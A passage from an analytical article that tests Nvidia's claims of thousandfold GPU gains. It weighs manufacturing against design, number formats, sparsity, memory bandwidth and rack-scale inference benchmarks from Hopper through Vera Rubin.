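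In Singapore, Dally gave a similar figure of 3 for the move from 28 nm to 4 nm and explained that he was counting performance per watt. He also said the names of process nodes exaggerate progress, because going from 28 nm to 4 nm sounds like a sevenfold shrink, but the spacing of the metal wires shrank by a factor of slightly less than three.

Performance per watt is a reasonable measure, because heat limits how many transistors a chip can use at once. Google's first TPU, an inference chip made on a 28 nm process, allows a rough test of Dally's 2.5. Epoch AI lists it at 92 trillion INT8 operations a second, and its power limit was 75 watts. The H100 does about 21 times as many dense INT8 operations a second, but only 2.3 times as many per watt. Both chips multiply matrices of 8-bit integers in dedicated circuits, so the comparison excludes most differences in design, and the result is close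 to Dally's figure.

The TPU also supports Dally's view that design mattered more. Though far less flexible, the TPU was 13 times as fast as the M40, which Nvidia released in the same year on the same class of process. The best example among Nvidia's own chips is the V100, which was 5.9 times as fast as the P100 with only 1.4 times as many transistors, at nearly the same density.

But Dally's list leaves out the increase in power draw. If manufacturing made each watt 2.5 times as productive, and the H100 draws three times as many watts, the two together give a 7.5-fold gain in speed. The other three factors must then multiply to about 130, not 400, to reach a thousandfold gain.

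Another way to divide the credit is by transistors, since tensor cores need room on the chip. The share left for design depends heavily on this choice:

| What counts as manufacturing | Its factor | Left for design |
|---|---|---|
| Performance per watt (Dally) | 2.5x | 400x |
| Performance per watt, plus higher power | 7.5x | 130x |
| Number of transistors | 11x | 90x |
| All of the gain in ordinary FP32 speed | 17x | 60x |

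Some of the gain attributed to manufacturing in the last row came from design. The M40 was 1.7 times as fast as the K20X in FP32 on the same process node, an improvement that fits none of Dally's four factors. Even so, design accounts for more of the gain than manufacturing in every row.

### Low precision and sparsity in practice

Shorter numbers help only if the model still gives good answers. According to *IEEE Spectrum*'s report on the keynote, which StatNano (2023) reposted, the H100 uses 8-bit numbers for certain parts of large language models and has two FP8 formats, one with more accuracy and one with more range. Developers also need time to adapt to new formats. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) examined the formats developers used to train notable models. For training at least, the gain therefore reaches most users years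 after the chip does.

The INT8 format in Dally's chart is hard to use for language models. It has 256 evenly spaced values, so if a few numbers in a layer are very large, the gaps between values must be wide and many small numbers round to zero. NVIDIA recommends FP8 for such cases because its exponent lets the gaps grow with the size of the number.

Baseten, which runs models for customers, ran into this problem with the language model Mistral 7B. Storing only the weights in INT8 preserved quality but limited the speed-up, because the rest of the calculation stayed in FP16. Converting everything to INT8 made the output unacceptably bad, and the company moved to FP8.

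Where 8 bits do work, the speedup is often less than the doubling in peak speed, though the saving in memory is more dependable. In a test by the research firm AIMultiple, FP8 gave 1.5 times the throughput of a 16-bit format and lowered the score on a broad knowledge test of 12,000 questions by 0.6 percentage points. The speech-recognition company Speechmatics warns that converting numbers between formats can offset the gain from faster multiplication.

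Sparsity is the weakest of the four factors. Dally said only that for some networks "you can prune out half or more of the neurons" without losing accuracy. The H100 requires a stricter pattern, two zeros in every group of four weights, so a developer must usually prune the model and then retrain it to recover accuracy. A model that hasn't been pruned this way gains nothing from the feature. Del Sozzo and colleagues report sparse speeds separately for this reason, and note that US export rules for AI chips count only dense operations.

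### Memory as the bottleneck

All of Dally's figures are theoretical peaks. Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that training typically uses 20% to 70% of a chip's peak speed. Nvidia also calculates the peaks at a boost clock speed, which Del Sozzo and colleagues say a chip can hold only for a limited time.

Chips can also improve in ways that peak speed doesn't measure. Another of Dally's slides shows results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark for training. New software alone made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast as in its first results. The H100 was up to 6.7 times as fast as the A100 in those first results, though its peak speed is only 3.2 times the A100's. Better software brings a chip closer to its peak speed, so these gains also have a limit.

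The biggest gap between peak and real speed appears when a chip waits for data. In Dally's energy table, reading a 32-bit number from external memory takes 640 picojoules, about 170 times as much as a 32-bit floating-point multiplication. Memory has also improved more slowly than arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read or write per second, doubles about every 3.4 years.

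During inference for a single user, the chip must read essentially every weight of a standard language model from memory to produce each token (a piece of text about as long as a short word). It uses each weight it reads for one multiplication and one addition. The H100 on Dally's slide reads 3.4 trillion bytes a second. With 8-bit weights, that allows 6.8 trillion operations a second, about 0.3% of the chip's dense peak.

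The K20X reads 250 billion bytes a second and needs four bytes for each FP32 weight, so by the same calculation it would reach 0.125 trillion. The gain for a single user is therefore about 54 times rather than 1,000, with nearly 14 times coming from faster memory and 4 times from shorter weights.

Operators can recover much of the lost speed by answering many users at once, because the chip then reads each weight once and uses it for all of them. By this simple estimate, the H100 needs about 300 simultaneous requests before arithmetic, rather than memory, limits its speed.

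## From one chip to whole systems, 2024 to 2026

At the end of his Hot Chips talk, Dally listed possible sources of further gains on a single chip, including logarithmic numbers, more kinds of sparsity and a separate scale factor for each small group of numbers. Nvidia has since built some of these into its chips. But from 2024 on, Huang's largest claims were about racks of 72 GPUs.

### A scale for each small group of numbers

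A few large numbers cause more trouble at 4 bits than in INT8, because a 4-bit integer format has only about 15 values, from −7 to 7. Dally's remedy, VS-Quant, stores one scale factor for every group of 16 to 64 numbers. Multiplying a stored integer by its group's scale factor gives the value it represents.

Suppose a layer contains the weights 0.02, −0.03, 0.05 and 0.07, followed by 2, −3, 5 and 7. With a single scale of 1, the last four are stored exactly and the first four round to zero. If the first four have their own scale of 0.01, the chip can store both groups as 2, −3, 5 and 7 and lose nothing. Real groups are longer and usually need some rounding, but with separate scales a large number reduces precision only within its own group.

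The scales add little arithmetic. If a group of weights w has scale s, and the inputs a that they multiply have scale t, then

(s·w₁)(t·a₁) + (s·w₂)(t·a₂) + … = s·t·(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …)

The chip does all the multiplications inside the bracket on short integers and applies the scales once at the end. On a small test chip that Dally described, supporting VS-Quant increased energy use by only 0.8%.

NVFP4, the 4-bit floating-point format of the Blackwell generation, uses the same idea. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, explain that every 16 numbers share one scale. The scale takes 8 bits, which adds half a bit to each number, so NVFP4 uses 4.5 bits per number. Huang has said that inference in NVFP4 loses no precision. That is nearly right on the available evidence. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *InferenceX v2*, a benchmark by SemiAnalysis, found that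 the language model DeepSeek R1 scored very slightly higher in FP8. Their test was easy, though, and a harder one might show a larger difference.

Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, adds a codebook, which was also on Dally's slides. For each weight, the chip stores a 3-bit index into a table of eight values, and 512 weights share a table. Including its share of the table, each weight takes 3.125 bits. The 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, would fit in the memory of four Rubin GPUs instead of the six they need in NVFP4. The codebook doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic, because the chip looks up each value and multiplies it in FP8.

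Rubin can also apply structured sparsity to activations, the intermediate results that pass between layers. It does this while the model runs, so developers don't have to retrain it. Ibarra and colleagues write that nobody used the older version, which worked on weights. If so, the factor of two for sparsity in Dally's thousandfold gain brought no speedup in practice. They add that Nvidia has published no accuracy data for the new version.

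The Rubin formats they describe do not include logarithmic numbers. Multiplying two such numbers only requires adding their logarithms, and on Dally's slides a 4-bit logarithmic format has a worst-case rounding error of 9%, against 33% for 4-bit integers. But the chip must convert the products back from logarithms before it can sum them. A 4-bit floating-point format has an error of 13%, so switching from it to logarithmic numbers would improve accuracy less than switching from integers.

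Nvidia cut the length of its numbers from 32 bits to 4 in three halvings. At most two halvings remain, to 2 bits and then to 1. If each doubles the speed, as earlier ones usually did, chips will become four times as fast, which is two years' growth at the pace Dally described. Storage per number would shrink less, from 4.5 bits to 1.5, unless the scales shrink too. A 2-bit number can take only four values, so many models may be too inaccurate even at 2 bits.

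### From chips to racks

In March 2024 Huang promised that the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked Blackwell GPUs, would be up to 30 times as fast at inference as the H100. SemiAnalysis objected at the time that he had compared a bad case for the older generation in FP8 with a reasonable case for the new one in FP4.

Huang made the claim general in January 2025. "Our systems are progressing way faster than Moore's Law," he told the news site TechCrunch, as TechSpot reported. He said that Nvidia's AI chips had improved 1,000 times in ten years, and put the rack's lead over the H100 at 30 to 40 times. A thousandfold gain in ten years is about fourfold every two years, while the rack gained 30-fold in a single two-year generation. Huang attributed the progress to Nvidia designing the chip, system, libraries and algorithms together. He was calling this "extreme co-design" by the time of his Washington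 keynote that October, which Bellamkonda describes in *The Death of Moore's Law and the Birth of the AI Factory*.

Huang went further at GTC in March 2026. According to NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026), he said that a Blackwell rack delivered 35 times Hopper's performance per watt, whereas Moore's law would have given 1.5 times. He added that Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis had accused him of "sandbagging" because the real figure was 50 times.

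This is a much slower Moore's law than the one Huang used in 2018. A gain of 1.5 times every two years comes to about 2.8 times in five years, whereas in 2018 he allowed ten times. At the 2018 pace, Moore's law would have given a gain of 2.5 times between Hopper and Blackwell, and Blackwell would be ahead of it by a factor of 14 instead of 23. The 1.5 figure is generous as an estimate of what smaller transistors now contribute per watt, since Dally's factor of 2.5 in ten years works out to 1.2 every two years. But it describes what is left of Moore's law, so the 2026 ratio uses a lower baseline than the 2018 one.

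### Where the gain comes from

Better silicon explains little of the 35-fold improvement. By Nvidia's specifications, each second the GB300 can do 2.5 times as many dense 8-bit operations as the H100 and read about 2.4 times as much data from memory. But it draws up to 1,400 watts, twice as much as the H100, so both figures are only about 20 to 25% higher per watt.

Huang credited the rest to NVFP4, the 72 linked GPUs and new software. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The links help operators spread these experts over many GPUs, so that each GPU has fewer weights to read. DeepSeek R1 has about 670 billion weights, so if 32 GPUs share one copy, each has to read only about 21 billion. If the same GPUs work in groups of eight, each group needs its own copy, so each GPU has to read four times as many.

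Because the GPUs share one copy, they constantly send tokens to each other. Each can send 900 gigabytes a second inside the rack, compared with typically 50 to 100 between ordinary eight-GPU servers.

Nvidia's program Dynamo splits inference into two stages and gives each its own group of GPUs. In the first stage, called prefill, the GPUs process the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In the second, called decode, they produce the answer one token at a time and spend most of their time reading memory. When the same GPUs do both, new prompts keep interrupting answers in progress.

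Patel and colleagues roughly measured these effects. Per GPU, the newer rack outperformed the H100 by up to 100 times when it used FP4 and up to 65 times when both used FP8, so the shorter format contributed a factor of about 1.5. To isolate the effect of the links between GPUs, they compared Blackwell GPUs in a rack with Blackwell GPUs in ordinary servers. The rack produced almost three times as many tokens per GPU when each user received 60 tokens a second, but had nearly no advantage at 130. In a later SemiAnalysis test, the rack had an advantage of up to 4.4 times at 125 tokens a second, so the speed at which the advantage disappears varies. Splitting inference into stages explains little of the lead over the H100 in these tests, because the H100s also used that technique.

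The chip contributes a factor of 2.5, the links 3 and the format 1.5, which multiply to about 11 per GPU. The rest of the hundredfold lead depends on how fast the operator wants the system to answer.

### The effect of response speed

An operator who serves many users at once gets more tokens from each GPU, but every user waits longer. Patel and colleagues compare the choice to one between a bus and a racing car. As the speed required for each user rises, older hardware has to serve fewer users at a time, until it can't reach that speed at all. Just before that point, its total output is so small that almost any newer system looks enormously better.

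The table shows this for three pairs of systems. The first pair comes from the article list of SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX*, the second from Patel and colleagues, and the third from Ibarra and colleagues.

| Comparison | Measure | Tokens per second for each user | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 over H100 | Tokens per dollar | 22 | 4.0x |
| B200 over H100 | Tokens per dollar | 110 | 8.2x |
| Blackwell rack over H100 | Tokens per dollar | 40 | 9.7x |
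| Blackwell rack over H100 | Tokens per dollar | 116 | 65x |
| Vera Rubin rack over GB300 rack | Tokens per megawatt | Up to 100 | About 2x |
| Vera Rubin rack over GB300 rack | Tokens per megawatt | About 200 | About 4x |
| Vera Rubin rack over GB300 rack | Tokens per megawatt | 300 | 5.4x |

Huang's figure of 50 times applies near the top of such a curve. Patel and colleagues measured a hundredfold lead per GPU at 116 tokens a second, which is about 50 times per watt going by the chips' maximum power alone. The middle of the range for companies selling DeepSeek R1 online was about 35 tokens a second, where the gain is closer to tenfold. That is still far more than any version of Moore's law would give in one generation, and SemiAnalysis withdrew its criticism of the 2024 promise. Anyone can rerun its benchmark, and engineers from both Nvidia and AMD help to tune their own entries.

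In *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance*, AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs, objects to other settings in Nvidia's cost comparison at GTC, which used FP4 and multi-token prediction, in which a model drafts several tokens and then checks them in one pass. In one example from Patel and colleagues, multi-token prediction alone cut the cost of a million tokens from $0.251 to $0.057. AMD says that without it, and with both chips using FP8, its MI355X is cheaper to run than the GB300 at 60 or more tokens a second per user. The objection has some merit, but Patel and colleagues say the leading AI companies do use FP4, so Nvidia's choice of format is closer to how its biggest customers work.

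Nvidia's figures for Rubin also depend on the age of the software. The company advertised a tenfold gain per megawatt over Blackwell at about 150 tokens a second, based on tests by the cloud company CoreWeave. The Blackwell results dated from 2025. Ibarra and colleagues replaced them with results from July 2026 and got the smaller ratios in the table. They had not verified CoreWeave's Rubin measurements, which came from a pre-production rack, and they expect Rubin to improve as its software matures. Rubin also costs more to own, at $3.57 per GPU-hour against $2.36 for the GB300, so its lead per dollar is even smaller.

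The ratios change again with the workload. AgentX, a newer SemiAnalysis test, replays long coding sessions by AI agents. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports that the GB300 does up to 15 times as much work per megawatt as Hopper on this test, less than half of what Huang claimed in March. It also reports that Rubin does up to 30 times as much as the GB300, compared with two to five times as much on DeepSeek R1. NVIDIA measured the 30-fold gain itself, at 160 tokens a second per user, and published it before SemiAnalysis had reviewed it.

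### 350 times and 40 million times

In the March keynote, Huang also said that a one-gigawatt site's token output would rise 350-fold in two years, from 2 million to 700 million, presumably per second. He had just credited Blackwell with a 35-fold gain at one level of service and Rubin with a further tenfold gain at the most expensive level. The 350 may be the product of these two gains.

The starting figure of 2 million tokens a second is very low for a gigawatt site. If a Hopper GPU needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, a gigawatt can run 500,000 of them, and each would produce only four tokens a second. Sixteen H100s would average the same rate per GPU if they served a single customer at 64 tokens a second, and few operators would run a site that way.

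Huang's own revenue example gives a more modest result. He divided a site's power equally among four levels of service, from free to premium, and estimated that revenue would grow fivefold with Blackwell and fivefold again with Rubin, or 25 times in two generations. Fast tokens sell for more, so revenue growth differs from growth in token output, but his estimate is closer to what a buyer with mixed customers could expect.

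The largest number in the speech came from a video, in which the Vera Rubin platform was said to provide "40 million times more compute in just ten years". The video started with the DGX-1 of 2016, which had eight GPUs and a peak of 170 trillion operations a second. A Vera Rubin rack has 72 GPUs and a peak of 3.6 million trillion operations a second (3.6 exaflops). That is about 21,000 times the peak of the DGX-1, or 2,400 times as much per GPU. Reaching 40 million times the DGX-1's peak would take about 1,900 racks.

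The 2,400-fold gain per GPU also reflects a switch from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers. Weighting each operation by its number of bits, as Epoch AI does, reduces the gain to about 590-fold. NVIDIA's *2026 Highlights* (2026), a summary of the conference, still repeats the 2,400 figure in a quotation from the press.

Dally's single-chip trend has roughly continued in peak performance. A Rubin GPU reaches 50,000 trillion operations a second, 12.5 times the H100's figure on his chart, which is a doubling about every 13 months since 2022. Nvidia achieved this by using 4-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones and putting a second large piece of silicon in each GPU.

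### Berlin, October 2026

By late 2026 Nvidia was presenting the output of a whole power-limited site as the measure of progress. Andy730's *英伟达副总裁Ian Buck：从 Vera Rubin 平台看 Agentic AI 时代的算力演进* reports that Ian Buck called total tokens per megawatt the only key metric and spoke of gains of 10 to 30 times per generation. In 2018 Buck had put GPU progress at 1.7 times a year. The new metric is sensible for site owners, since many sites are short of power, but it can't be compared with Buck's earlier rate because it combines chips, networks, software and response speed in one number.

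Huang repeated in Berlin on 21 October that Moore's law had basically reached its end. He concluded that Nvidia must design everything together, from the chip through software and algorithms to the whole infrastructure, according to *英伟达黄仁勋：人工智能正在推动人类历史上规模最为庞大的基础设施建设* (2026) in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. But Kerravala (2026) observed in *Nvidia turns the AI factory into a product* that Huang spent little of the keynote on chips. Huang instead calculated that a one-gigawatt site costs about $50 billion and earns about $40 billion a year, so a three-month delay loses $10 billion.

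The main hardware announcement was the DSX POD, a set of seven Vera Rubin racks that arrives cabled and tested. Nvidia says it cuts installation at a prepared site from six months to as little as 14 days. With the same chips, opening five and a half months earlier would earn the owner of a 100-megawatt site about $1.8 billion at Huang's revenue figure.
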